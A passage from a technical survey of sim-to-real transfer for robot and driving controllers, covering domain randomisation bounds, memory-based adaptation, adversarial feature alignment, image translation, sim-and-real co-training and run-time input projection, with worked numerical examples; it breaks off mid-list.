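These results concern very long tasks. With ten worlds, $D = 10$ and the unstated constant assumed to be 1, the bound in Theorem 2 falls below the trivial bound $H$ only after about 1.7 million steps. That is about 19 hours at 25 actions a second, whereas the puck-pushing arm had 100 actions per episode. The theorem helps explain why randomisation and memory work well together, but it could not have predicted the arm's success rate.

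It also assumes finite sets of states and actions. In *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, Xu and Tran (2026) observe that every such bound they know of needs at least a finite set of actions, while a motor's voltage can vary continuously.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The condition that every state is reachable from every other is essential. To show this, Chen and colleagues construct a task that amounts to a choice between $M$ doors. In each world, one door leads to a room that gives a reward at every step for the rest of the episode. The others lead to rooms that give no reward, and no room has an exit. The good door varies between worlds, and nothing before the choice indicates which one it is.

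The policy can only choose among the $M$ doors at random, so it chooses wrong with probability $1 - 1/M$. With ten doors it loses 90% of the possible reward on average, however long the episode, so the loss grows in proportion to the episode length $H$ rather than to $\sqrt{H}$. Memory doesn't help, because the only informative action cannot be undone.

Chen and colleagues consider the condition natural for many robot tasks, citing a mechanical arm, which can return to any position in a short time. A crash violates the condition. A car that learns how slippery the road is by hitting the vehicle in front cannot use that information, and neither can a walking robot that breaks a leg in a fall. For driving, the square-root guarantee therefore covers at most the uncertainties the car can resolve safely.

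### The chance of sampling a world like the real one

Friction and mass can take any value within a range, so a real simulator has infinitely many settings, and the probability of drawing exactly the right one is zero. Theorem 4 deals with this case by counting near misses:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi_{\text{DR}}) = O\left(\frac{D\sqrt{d_e H\log\big(H\cdot\mathcal{N}\big)}}{\nu(\mathcal{C}_\epsilon)} + L\epsilon\right).$$

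Here $\nu(\mathcal{C}_\epsilon)$ is the probability that a random draw gives a world within distance $\epsilon$ of the real one. The constant $L$ limits how much the policy's reward can differ between two worlds in that neighbourhood, relative to the distance between them. The quantities $d_e$ and $\mathcal{N}$ measure how complicated the set of worlds is. Increasing $\epsilon$ raises $\nu(\mathcal{C}_\epsilon)$, which is in the denominator, but also raises the term $L\epsilon$.

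The division by $\nu(\mathcal{C}_\epsilon)$ and the factor $M$ in the finite case both arise because a policy with a small average loss can still have a large loss in a rarely sampled part of the range.

The probability of sampling parameters close to those of the real world can be very small. Suppose a simulator has $d$ parameters, each drawn uniformly and independently from its range, and a sample counts as close if every parameter is within 5% of its range's width of the true value. Each parameter then has a probability of 0.1 of being close, so the probability that all of them are close is $0.1^d$, which is 1 in 100 for two parameters and 1 in 10 billion for ten. The probability is lower still if any true value is near the end of its range.

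Peng and colleagues trained the policy for their arm on about a million simulated episodes. With two parameters of this kind, about 10,000 of those episodes would be close to the real world. With six, about one would be, and with ten, almost certainly none would.

When the denominator is this small, the bound exceeds $H$ and no longer excludes anything. The policy can still succeed, because Theorem 4 only limits the loss from above. The arm's simulator had 95 random parameters, yet the policy succeeded in 89% of real trials, probably because most of the parameters had little effect on the task and because a network trained on scattered samples often does well between them. The number that matters is how many parameters the policy's reward is sensitive to, which engineers rarely know in advance.

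The calculation also shows a conflict between the first two premises. Widening the simulator's ranges makes them more likely to include the real world, but makes each draw less likely to be close to it. If the tolerance stays the same in physical units, doubling the width of every range halves the probability that a given parameter is drawn within tolerance. With ten parameters, the probability of a close draw falls by a factor of about 1,000.

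Even perfect training may produce a policy that does badly in a rare world. Chen and colleagues prove this with an example that has two actions and, for a task of 100 steps, 405 equally likely worlds. One action always earns 0.5 per step. The other earns less than 0.25 in 404 of the worlds and 1 in the remaining one. Trying the second action once would reveal which kind of world it is, but it would lose more than 0.25 in each of the 404 worlds, or over 101 in total, and gain at most 50 in the remaining one. The policy with the best average therefore never tries it, and in the remaining world it earns 50 when it could have earned 100. More training would not change this, because the policy already maximises the average.

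### Memory policies and rapid motor adaptation

The third premise, that one policy can do well in every setting, is rarely true of a policy without memory, because it has to compromise between settings. A policy with memory can behave differently in each one.

The policies for the arm and the hand learned what to remember from reward alone. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) introduced rapid motor adaptation, a method for four-legged robots that makes estimating the physical conditions an explicit part of training. In simulation, an encoder network receives the true physical parameters, such as the load and the friction, and compresses them into a short list of numbers. A base policy learns to walk with this list as an extra input. The true parameters are unknown on a real robot, so an adaptation module learns, also in simulation, to estimate the same list from the robot's recent movements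 and commands.

Kumar and colleagues' robot walked over rocks, slippery and soft ground, long vegetation, stairs and sand using a single policy, with no retraining or calibration on the hardware.

However, both networks stay fixed during use. Xie, Sobanbabu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FADA* that new data can therefore influence the robot only through a mapping learned in simulation.

They tested a controller of this type on two tasks with humanoid robots. One robot had to walk along a ramp and back, and another had to drag a laundry basket weighing about 6 kg across a line. The controller failed all five trials of each task. The team's own controller succeeded in four of five trials on the ramp and all five with the basket, after they retrained one of its networks with about two minutes of data from the real robot. Before retraining, it had succeeded once in each task, so its design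 may account for a small part of the difference. The trials were few, and the team built the failed controller itself as a baseline.

Another simulation test took a controller outside its training range. The controller was trained with loads of −3 to 6 kg on the robot's torso, then tested in a different simulator with a load of 20 kg. Although it used the robot's recent history as an input, it completed on average only 43% of the commanded steps before it failed. After retraining on two minutes of data at that load, it completed 94%.

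Controllers sometimes tolerate conditions outside the range sampled in training, but the method does not guarantee it. The arm coped with a packet of crisps under its puck, and the hand managed several moves in a rubber glove, though neither change had appeared in training.

### The worn tyres

The car with worn tyres brings these points together. Suppose its simulator draws one friction coefficient $\mu$ between tyre and road for each episode, uniformly between 0.5 and 1. On a level road, a car that brakes as hard as its tyres allow from speed $v$ stops within

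$$s = \frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. From 50 km/h, this is 11 metres on good tyres with $\mu = 0.9$ and 16 metres on worn ones with $\mu = 0.6$. At the lower end of the trained range, it is 20 metres.

A policy without memory has to keep one distance for all tyres. Leaving 20 metres for braking is safe throughout the range but needlessly slow in traffic on good tyres, while leaving 14 works well on most draws but causes a collision with the car in front on the rest. A policy with memory can estimate $\mu$ from how quickly the car slowed in earlier stops and leave 11 or 16 metres accordingly. Randomisation works as intended here, and the controller can adjust to aged tyres without being given their condition.

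It depends on stops that reveal the tyres' condition. In gentle braking, even worn tyres have more than enough grip, so the car slows almost exactly as it would on new ones. The first stop hard enough to reveal the wear may therefore be an emergency stop, as with the doors that lock behind the policy.

In heavy rain, $\mu$ for the same tyres is 0.3 and the car needs 33 metres to stop, but the policy was not trained on any value below 0.5. It may extrapolate sensibly, or it may act as if $\mu$ were 0.5 and leave 20 metres, 13 too few.

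Engineers could extend the range to 0.2, but the policy would need more training and would drive more cautiously until its observations indicated good grip. The wider range would still not cover aquaplaning, in which the tyres ride up on a film of water above a certain speed and suddenly lose most of their grip. A simulator that keeps $\mu$ constant throughout an episode cannot reproduce this sudden loss at any value of $\mu$.

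### Effects the simulator lacks

Aquaplaning illustrates a general weakness in the first premise. Randomisation varies only the quantities that the simulator contains, so widening the ranges cannot cover an effect that has no parameter.

Aljalbout and colleagues list many such effects. Robot parts wear, and motors behave differently when they heat up. Real contact surfaces deform, and their friction depends on how fast they slide, while most simulators treat contact as a few points with simplified friction. Manufacturers build filters and protective limits into motor controllers and often don't disclose the details. Sensor errors depend on motion, temperature and lighting, and successive errors tend to be similar, but many simulators add independent random noise of constant size. Simulated people usually follow set movement patterns.

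When a simulator omits an effect, randomising a related quantity may not be enough. For example, a motor's maximum torque depends on the battery's voltage, which falls under heavy load and varies with the battery's temperature and age. Few simulators model this. Engineers can draw a random motor strength for each episode, but this imitates a battery that is weak throughout, not one that is adequate while the robot walks and weakens when it jumps.

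Researchers often add random forces and delays to stand in for effects the simulator leaves out, as Andrychowicz and colleagues did with the robot hand. Others record the real machine and train a network to correct the simulator's errors. This correction can capture effects that the simulator has no parameter for, but it needs data from the real machine, which randomisation was supposed to make unnecessary.

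### Is randomisation needed at all?

In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) conclude that varying the dynamics is in some settings neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer to a real robot. They trained walking policies for the Laikago, a four-legged robot, in one fixed simulation, and these policies worked on the real robot without any adaptation. An earlier project had reported that policies for the same robot model and similar gaits failed when transferred directly.

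To find out why their result differed, they changed two design choices to resemble those of the earlier project. First, they removed the estimate of the body's velocity that their policy normally received. Without it, the robot often fell sideways when pacing, a gait in which the two legs on each side swing together. Second, they made the joints stiffer. Each joint has a simple controller that works like a damped spring, pulling the joint towards an angle the policy has chosen. With soft springs, the leg gives way when a foot lands early or late, so errors in the simulated contact matter less. With springs four times as stiff, trotting policies failed on the real robot. Training with random masses, motor stiffness and delays did not fix either problem.

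Randomisation also made some measures of performance worse. With the original design, a trotting policy trained on random dynamics reached 0.9 m/s, compared with 1.1 m/s for one trained without. In the simulated tests of the pacing policy that lacked velocity data, randomisation raised the longest delay the policy could tolerate from 12 to 38 milliseconds, but lowered the extra load it could carry from 18 to 9 kg and the sideways push it could withstand from 22 to 13 newtons. The real robot's delay was below 4 milliseconds, so it did not need the extra delay tolerance.

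Randomisation clearly helped in one case, that of delay. Policies trained without it failed when the delay exceeded 17 milliseconds. A policy trained with only the delay randomised, up to 20 milliseconds, coped with 32 milliseconds in simulation and on the robot. Peng and colleagues had likewise found that randomising timing mattered more for their robot arm than randomising friction or mass. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend looking for the few parameters that transfer is sensitive to and randomising only those.

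The evidence from Xie and colleagues has limits, some of which they acknowledge. To protect the hardware, they tested only one policy per gait for robustness on the real robot, and they expect a larger reality gap for running and jumping. Other robots have needed random delays or a learned model of their motors. The policies also had no memory, so the loss of speed is partly due to the compromise a memoryless policy has to make. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that policies which use their history to cross difficult terrain do need varied training, but note that the work on those policies varies the terrain rather than the robot.

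Xu and Tran found that two tasks on the same machine, a cart on a short track with a pendulum hinged to it, can differ in their need for randomisation. A policy for balancing the pendulum upright, trained in a single accurate simulation, worked on the real cart at once and recovered from taps that tilted the pendulum by up to about 14 degrees. A policy for swinging the pendulum up from below, trained in a similar way, switched the motor rapidly between extremes and broke the cart's plastic wheels in under two seconds.

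Xu and Tran added a filter to smooth the motor commands and trained several new swing-up policies. The only one that worked on the real cart had trained with three motor parameters varied by up to 5%. Policies trained with no variation failed, as did those trained with four parameters or all of them varied by up to 10%. The successful policy also differed from some of the others in how gradually the variation increased during training, and Xu and Tran call their results evidence from a limited campaign. Still, the experiment is a small example of how randomisation can be too narrow or too wide.

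### Choosing the ranges

Someone therefore has to choose which parameters to vary and how far. Haldar, Johannsmeier and colleagues (2026) note in *Point Bridge* that this often takes careful tuning and considerable human effort. Automatic domain randomisation removes much of the manual work by widening a range when the policy does well in simulation, but it does so without information about where in that range the real machine lies.

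Simulated results can be a poor guide to the choice. Most of the swing-up policies that failed on Xu and Tran's cart had brought the pendulum up in all 100 simulated episodes with moderate noise. The policy that worked on the cart stood out only under the heaviest simulated noise, with 100 successes against at most 88 for any other. Simulated scores were also misleading about the manual ranges for the robot hand.

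Aljalbout and colleagues describe a statistic for this problem, the sim-to-real correlation coefficient. Engineers run several policies in both the simulator and the real world, then calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. If it is close to 1, they can compare randomisation ranges in simulation and trust the resulting ranking. If it is close to 0, they need to test every change on the robot, which removes much of the benefit of simulation.

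The same survey also cites a method by Tiboni and colleagues that estimates suitable ranges from existing recordings of the real system, which can partly compensate for effects the simulator lacks. The ranges are then based on the machine's observed behaviour instead of an engineer's guess. However, this weakens one of the original attractions of randomisation, that it needs no data from where the controller will work.

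## Domain adaptation during training: aligning simulated and real data

Randomisation is meant to make real data unnecessary, whereas domain adaptation uses real data that are cheap to collect. Engineers can record a foggy road with just a camera. It costs much more to label every frame with the correct steering angle, or to let an unfinished controller drive in fog and learn from the results.

Training-time domain adaptation therefore combines many simulated examples, for which the simulator supplies the correct answers, with a smaller or less informative set of real ones. The literature calls the two sets the source domain and the target domain. In feature alignment, a network learns internal features that look the same for both domains. In image translation, a network restyles the simulated images as real ones, and the controller trains on the results. (Translating in the other direction,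 from real to familiar, happens while the controller is in use and raises different problems.)

### Feature alignment

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, divide a network into three parts. An encoder $G_f$ turns each input into a list of numbers, its features. A predictor $G_y$ computes the answer from the features, for example whether to brake. A domain classifier $G_d$ receives the same features and predicts whether the input was simulated or real. Training uses the quantity

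$$E=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(G_y(G_f(x_i)),y_i\big)-\lambda\Big[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(G_d(G_f(x_i)),0\big)+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell\big(G_d(G_f(x'_j)),1\big)\Big].$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are simulated inputs with correct answers $y_i$, and $x'_1,\dots,x'_m$ are real inputs without answers. The labels 0 and 1 stand for "simulated" and "real", and $\ell$ is a penalty for a wrong prediction. The first sum is the task loss, and the bracket is the domain classifier's loss. The positive number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the classifier's loss relative to the task loss.

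Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce $E$, while it adjusts the domain classifier to increase $E$ by reducing the classifier's own loss. This adversarial training pushes the encoder towards features that are useful for the task in simulation and from which the domain classifier cannot recover the domain.

Neural networks learn by passing a gradient, which indicates how each parameter affects the loss, backwards from the output through the layers. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) trains all three parts at once by inserting a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the domain classifier. This layer passes features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ on the way back. As the classifier learns to tell the domains apart, the encoder therefore learns to produce features that make them harder to distinguish.

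The domain classifier's error rate can also be used to estimate how far apart the domains are. If the classifier mislabels a proportion $\epsilon$ of new examples, the estimated distance is $2(1-2\epsilon)$, which is 2 when it is never wrong and 0 when it does no better than chance. After training, engineers discard the domain classifier and run real inputs through the encoder and predictor.

Ganin and colleagues tested the method on classifying images, classifying product reviews and recognising the same pedestrian in different pictures, not on controllers. Roboticists adopted it later. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) cites work by Fang and colleagues that used an adversarial domain loss to transfer several grasping tasks from simulation to real robots.

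### Image translation and the cycle-consistency loss

Image translation changes the controller's training images rather than its network. Pairs of images showing the same scene in simulation and in reality would be ideal but are rarely available, so methods such as CycleGAN learn from unpaired collections of simulated and real images.

Let $G$ be a network that turns a simulated image $x$ into a realistic one, and $F$ a network that turns a real image $x'$ into one in the simulator's style. A third network, the discriminator $D_{\text{real}}$, estimates the probability that an image is real. The adversarial loss for $G$ is

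$$L_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{real}}\big[\log D_{\text{real}}(x')\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{sim}}\big[\log\big(1-D_{\text{real}}(G(x))\big)\big],$$

where the averages run over the real and the simulated images. Training adjusts $D_{\text{real}}$ to raise this quantity and $G$ to lower it, so $G$ produces increasingly convincing images. A matching loss $L'_{\text{adv}}$, with a discriminator for simulated images, trains $F$.

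Convincing images are not enough. $G$ could turn a simulated left-hand bend into a flawless picture of a right-hand one, and the controller would then learn to steer left in right-hand bends. The cycle-consistency loss makes this harder by requiring that an image survive a round trip:

$$L_{\text{cyc}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{sim}}\big[\lVert F(G(x))-x\rVert_1\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{real}}\big[\lVert G(F(x'))-x'\rVert_1\big].$$

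Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. Training minimises $L_{\text{adv}}+L'_{\text{adv}}+\beta L_{\text{cyc}}$ over $G$ and $F$, where $\beta$ sets the weight of the round-trip loss.

The cycle-consistency loss $L_{\text{cyc}}$ guarantees only that the original image can be recovered. If $G$ mirrored every image and $F$ mirrored it back, the loss would be zero, but the steering labels would be wrong because left and right had been swapped. The discriminators could not detect the error either if mirrored scenes were as common as the originals.

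### Early results in grasping and driving

The best-known early evidence comes from robot arms that pick objects out of a bin. Bousmalis and colleagues (2018), in *Using Simulation and Domain Adaptation to Improve Efficiency of Deep Robotic Grasping*, combined simulated grasps with unlabelled real images and reached about the same success rate as training on 939,777 labelled real grasps. When they also used labelled real grasps, simulation and adaptation reduced the number needed for a given success rate by a factor of up to 50. The method still needed unlabelled images from real robots.

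*RL-CycleGAN* (Rao et al., 2020) keeps translation from changing an image's meaning by training a value network to predict the same future reward before and after translation. If translation moved the object away from the gripper, the prediction would change, so training penalises such changes. Robots trained with this requirement grasped better than those trained with ordinary image translation.

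In *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels*, Bewley and colleagues (2018) trained a lane-following controller using steering labels only from a simulator. They used image translation to connect the simulated views to real ones, and the controller then drove a real car on a rural road. Lane following suits this approach because the right steering depends mainly on the shape of the road, which a simulator can draw and image translation can preserve.

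### A bound on the real error

These successes raise the question of when a predictor trained on simulated answers should work on real inputs. Ben-David and colleagues gave the standard answer in a series of papers between 2006 and 2010. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}(h)$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}(h)$ be the proportions of simulated and real inputs on which a predictor $h$ is wrong. With unlimited data, their bound is

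$$\varepsilon_{\text{real}}(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}(h)+\text{div}+e^*.$$

The divergence, div, uses the available predictors to measure how different the two domains are. Any two predictors may disagree at different rates in simulation and in reality, and div is the largest such difference across all pairs. The last term, $e^*$, is the sum of the errors in simulation and in reality of $h^*$, the best single predictor for both domains.

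Three facts together give the bound. On a real input, $h$ can be wrong only if $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on real inputs exceeds their rate in simulation by at most div. In simulation, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}(h)+\varepsilon_{\text{sim}}(h^*)$. With finite data, the bound has a further term that shrinks as the samples grow.

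Ganin and colleagues designed their method around this result. Training on simulated answers reduces the first term. Alignment reduces the second, because the predictor takes features rather than raw inputs, and the features have similar distributions in simulation and reality. The method does not reduce $e^*$, and the encoder can increase it. Engineers cannot measure $e^*$ without real answers.

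### How perfect alignment can raise the error

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) construct an example of this in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. A small version has four simulated and four real inputs. Each input is a single number with a correct answer of 1 for "brake" or 0 for "don't brake".

| Simulated input | Correct answer | Real input | Correct answer | Feature after alignment |
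|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| −0.6 | 0 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| −0.4 | 1 | 1.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| −0.1 | 1 | 1.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

Before alignment, braking only when the input lies between −0.5 and 1.5 is right in all eight cases, so $e^*$ is 0. A predictor trained only on the simulated answers might instead learn to brake whenever the input exceeds −0.5. It would then brake for all four real inputs and be wrong on two, an error of 50%.

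Now suppose the encoder adds 1 to simulated inputs and subtracts 1 from real ones. Both domains then produce the features 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, so they are perfectly aligned, with a divergence of 0. The rule "brake if the feature exceeds 0.5" makes no mistakes in simulation but is wrong on every real input, so alignment has raised the real error from 50% to 100%. The correct answer for each feature in simulation is the opposite of the correct answer in the real domain, so any rule's simulated and real errors add up to 1, and $e^*$ has risen from 0 to 1.

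An encoder that replaced each real input $x$ by $2-x$ would have worked. The real features would again be 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, but with the same answers as in simulation, so the real error would be 0. Both encoders align the domains perfectly and allow perfect predictions in simulation, but a single labelled real input would be enough to choose the right one. *Representation Bayesian Risk Decompositions and Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2020) uses a similar pair of solutions to make the general point that one cannot tell them apart using unlabelled real data. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives another such example.

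Alignment can also fail when the correct action for each input is the same in simulation and reality, and only the frequencies of the inputs differ. Suppose engineers have filled the simulator with hazards, so braking is correct in 50% of simulated images but only 10% of real ones. A predictor that is always correct in simulation brakes for 50% of simulated images. If alignment is perfect, the real and simulated features have the same distribution, so the predictor also brakes for 50% of real images, and at least 40% of its decisions on real images are wrong.

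*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proves a lower bound of this kind that is weaker in this example but covers any number of possible answers. It calls methods that combine alignment with low source error "fundamentally flawed" when the answers' frequencies differ between domains. This criticism applies to exact alignment, which training rarely achieves in practice. Still, the example describes a common situation, because one reason to use a simulator is to practise rare events more often than they occur.

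The 2020 paper on risk decompositions helps explain why alignment often works. It examines one of the best-known successes, transferring a classifier of handwritten digits from plain to coloured backgrounds. There, the only representation that aligned the domains also matched the right answers. Fog is a similar problem if the foggy recordings cover the same mix of roads as the simulator, because then little changes except the images. But if the engineers recorded fog only on motorways, alignment might match foggy motorways with clear town streets.

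For controllers, the order of events provides some extra evidence about how to align simulated and real features. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a method by Yoneda and colleagues that adapts the encoder adversarially once it receives real images, while requiring the features to change from one moment to the next as they did in simulation. An encoder that reversed the meaning of a feature would often violate this requirement, because pressing the brake would appear to speed the car up.

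### Co-training on simulated and real data

Many robotics projects now take a more direct route and collect a few real examples with correct answers. In sim-and-real co-training, a policy learns from both sets at once by imitating demonstrations. Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, minimise

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{sim}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{real}},$$

where $L_{\text{sim}}$ and $L_{\text{real}}$ are the policy's average imitation losses on the simulated and the real demonstrations. In practice, $\alpha$ is the probability of drawing each training example from the simulated set. *HyperSim* (2026), which uses the same loss, notes that $\alpha=1$ means training on simulation alone, and sets $\alpha$ slightly below 1 to make use of a few real demonstrations. No term in the loss forces the two domains to match.

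Maddukuri and colleagues tested this on six tasks, three with a robot arm in a kitchen and three with the upper body of a humanoid robot at a table. People demonstrated each task 50 times on the real arm or 20 times on the real humanoid. The simulated data came in two versions. "Digital cousins" were simulations built to resemble the real task, with the same goal and categories of object but not the same objects or textures. The other version was more general, covering 20 kitchen tasks and 10 tabletop tasks not designed to match the real ones. The kitchen data did include counterparts of the arm's three real tasks, though many details differed, while the tabletop data included no counterparts of the humanoid's. Software turned a few dozen human demonstrations in simulation into thousands by cutting them into segments and fitting these to new object positions.

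Policies trained only on real demonstrations succeeded in 45.3% of trials on average. Adding the digital cousins raised this to about 81%, and adding both kinds of simulated data raised it to 83.2%. The paper's abstract reports this last gain as 38%, meaning percentage points, which is a relative increase of 84%.

A good part of this gain comes from one task, closing a cabinet door, where success rose from 10% to 100%. Doubling the real demonstrations to 100 would have raised the real-only policy's success on this task to 80%. Across the other five tasks, average success rose from 52% to 80%, or about 27 points. Each policy was also tested only 10 to 36 times per task, and each reported figure is the best result from three versions saved during training.

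Variety in the simulated data also helped with conditions that the real demonstrations did not include. When the humanoid had to move unfamiliar objects instead of the usual red cup, it succeeded 10% of the time with real data alone and 80% with co-training. When the researchers removed all real demonstrations with the cup in the middle of the workspace and then tested the humanoid with the cup there, co-training raised the success rate from 43% to 100%. The arm improved less, from 33% to 50% on new objects and from 11% to 28% in new positions.

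The method depends on the mix of real and simulated data and on the simulated camera position. With 20 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations of the cup task, the best result, 95% success, came from drawing 99% of examples from simulation. Above that share, success fell to as low as 60%. Rendering the simulated scenes from the wrong camera position lowered success from 95% to 70%. Adjusting the simulator's physics to match the real robot made no difference on this task, which is fairly gentle, so small errors in friction or mass have little effect.

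The content of the simulated data matters too. In another task, the humanoid had to pick up a Rubik's cube with its left hand, put it down, and move it to a basket with its right. Training on fifty real demonstrations gave 15% success, and adding 1,000 simulated demonstrations of the same task raised this to 50%. Adding simulated data from one-armed tasks instead reduced success to almost zero, because the robot tried to do everything with one arm. Co-training can fill gaps in the real demonstrations, but a large amount of simulated data showing the wrong manoeuvre can outweigh them. Similarly, simulated driving data without roundabouts could outweigh a few real recordings of them.

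### Restyling simulation with video models

Image translation is still used, now often with large video models. Maddukuri and colleagues fine-tuned CogVideoX, a text-to-video model, on recordings of the real cup task. They then added noise to the simulated videos and used the model to remove it, which replaced the simulator's textures with realistic ones.

Too little noise leaves the videos looking simulated, while too much moves the objects, so the recorded actions no longer match the video. The cycle-consistency loss was meant to solve this problem, and here the researchers handled it by choosing an intermediate noise level by hand.

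The benefit of restyling depended on how many simulated demonstrations the policy had. With 20 real and 20 simulated demonstrations, restyling raised success from 48% to 70%. With 100 simulated demonstrations it raised success from 73% to 80%, and with 1,000 the policies reached 95% with or without it. Maddukuri and colleagues conclude that randomised textures and restyled images complement co-training but are not necessary for it. For this task at least, more varied simulated data could make up for less realistic images.

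### How much alignment a controller needs

Feature alignment still matters in co-training, even though co-training works without an explicit alignment term. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) find that alignment arises anyway, and that too much of it does harm.

They study diffusion policies, which start from a random action and remove noise from it in steps. At each step, an ideal co-trained policy combines the correction suggested by the real data with the one suggested by the simulated data. The weight on the real data is

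$$\hat w=\frac{w\,p_{\text{real}}(a,z)}{w\,p_{\text{real}}(a,z)+(1-w)\,p_{\text{sim}}(a,z)}.$$

Here $w$ is the share of real examples in training ($1-\alpha$ in the earlier notation), $a$ is the partly denoised action, and $z$ is the feature of the current observation. $p_{\text{real}}$ is large when the real data contain many examples close to both $a$ and $z$, and $p_{\text{sim}}$ is large when the simulated data do.

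Suppose $w=0.1$ and the robot is in the real world. If simulated features lie far from real ones, $p_{\text{sim}}$ is almost 0 and $\hat w$ is almost 1, so the simulated data have almost no effect on the policy. If the features overlap completely, $p_{\text{sim}}$ can equal $p_{\text{real}}$. The weight on real data is then only 0.1, and the policy mostly outputs actions that suited the simulator. Between these extremes, for example when $p_{\text{sim}}$ is a tenth of $p_{\text{real}}$, the weight is about 0.53, so the policy uses the simulated data while still adjusting to the real robot.

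Experiments on three fairly difficult tasks, such as hanging up a mug, support this account. Lei and colleagues used 50 target-domain demonstrations and about 3,000 simulated ones per task, and in some experiments a second simulator replaced the real world. In most settings, closer alignment was associated with higher success, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.8. When they trained the encoder to separate the domains, average success fell from 52% to 47%. Yet a small classifier could still tell the domains apart almost perfectly from the co-trained policies' features, which would count as a failure of alignment under Ganin and colleagues' method.

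The tests on a real robot arm compared several ways of using the same data:

| Training method | Successes in 90 real trials |
|---|---|
| Real demonstrations only | 25 |
| Co-training | 46 |
| Co-training with adversarial alignment | 43 |
| Co-training with alignment and a domain tag | 63 |

The last method tags each input as simulated or real and uses the adversarial loss to align only the remaining features. The policy can then use what the domains have in common and still act differently in each. The paper's text gives the method's success rate as about 74%, but the counts come to 70%. For each co-training method, the table uses the best of three data mixes per task, which inflates all their results relative to real demonstrations alone. Adversarial alignment without the tag did not improve on plain co-training.

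Tests between two simulators give the most telling result for dynamics shifts. In one setting, the simulators looked alike but differed in the objects' mass, friction and size. In another, they also differed in appearance. Policies did better on two of the three tasks in the second setting, despite the larger gap. Lei and colleagues suggest that the visible difference helped the policy distinguish the two simulators. When only the physics differed, closer alignment could coincide with lower success.

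The car with worn tyres is one such case. Its images haven't changed, so alignment has no difference to remove. A few recordings from the worn car would show the correct actions, but a co-trained policy that sees only single images would mix these with the old actions. To tell them apart, it would need an input for the tyres' condition or a memory of how the car last braked.

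## Domain adaptation during use: replacing an unfamiliar input by a familiar one

Training-time adaptation needs recordings from the new domain before the controller starts work there. Run-time projection leaves the trained policy $\pi$ as it is, and a second program, the projector $g$, replaces each unfamiliar input $x^*$ with the closest familiar one from the support $S$. The replacement and the resulting action $a$ are

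$$g(x^*)=\arg\min_{x\in S} d(x,x^*),\qquad a=\pi\big(g(x^*)\big).$$

Here $d(x,x^*)$ is the distance between two inputs, and "arg min" selects the familiar input with the smallest distance. Few systems search through $S$. Usually a neural network generates the replacement, and its training determines what counts as close.

### What counts as close

The method works only if the replacement requires the same action as the original, and whether it does depends on $d$. Suppose a camera image has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and $d$ is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding pixels in two images. Thin fog that changes every pixel by 0.2 puts the image at a distance of 2,000 from the same image without fog. A distant pedestrian who covers 100 pixels and differs from the road behind by 0.5 on average contributes only 50, so deleting the pedestrian is a much smaller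 change under $d$ than clearing the fog.

Bisimulation, which Filos and colleagues mention alongside domain adaptation, compares situations by their consequences. Two states are close if every action earns a similar reward in both and leads on to similar states:

$$d(s,t)=\max_a\Big[\lvert R(s,a)-R(t,a)\rvert+\gamma\,W_d\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),P(\cdot\mid t,a)\big)\Big].$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$ is the distribution of the next state, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts the future. $W_d$ is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance appears on both sides of the formula because two next states are similar only if they have similar rewards and successors. For a small problem, one can compute the distances by setting them all to 0 and applying the formula repeatedly until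 they settle.

The distance between a road in clear weather and the same road in thin fog is 0 if the fog hides nothing and changes neither rewards nor movements. But if continuing to drive earns a reward of 1 on an empty road and −100 with a pedestrian directly ahead, the distance between these two states is at least 101, however few pixels the pedestrian covers.

With this measure, if the replacement $t$ lies within $\epsilon$ of the true state $s$, the long-term value of any action, assuming the best decisions afterwards, differs by at most $\epsilon$ between $s$ and $t$. Taking the best action for $t$ while in $s$ therefore loses at most $2\epsilon$ in long-term value compared with the best action for $s$, because the action taken may be worth up to $\epsilon$ less in $s$ than in $t$, and the best action for $s$ may be worth up to $\epsilon$ more.

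However, the formula requires the rewards and successors of the unfamiliar state, and a controller that had those would already have enough information to choose an action. Engineers can train an encoder so that distances between its features approximate bisimulation distances among the training states, but the encoder, like any other network, has to extrapolate to new kinds of input. Practical projectors use cruder substitutes for bisimulation distance.

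### Sampling plausible familiar images

McAllister and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. Training favours accurate reconstructions and keeps the codes close to a standard bell-shaped distribution, so that codes drawn from that distribution also give plausible images. In use, the method has four steps:

1. The encoder turns the camera image $x^*$ into a probability distribution over codes $z$, each a list of 32 numbers.
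2. The program draws a code, and the decoder turns it into an image $x$. Since the decoder has learned only from familiar images, $x$ tends to look like one.
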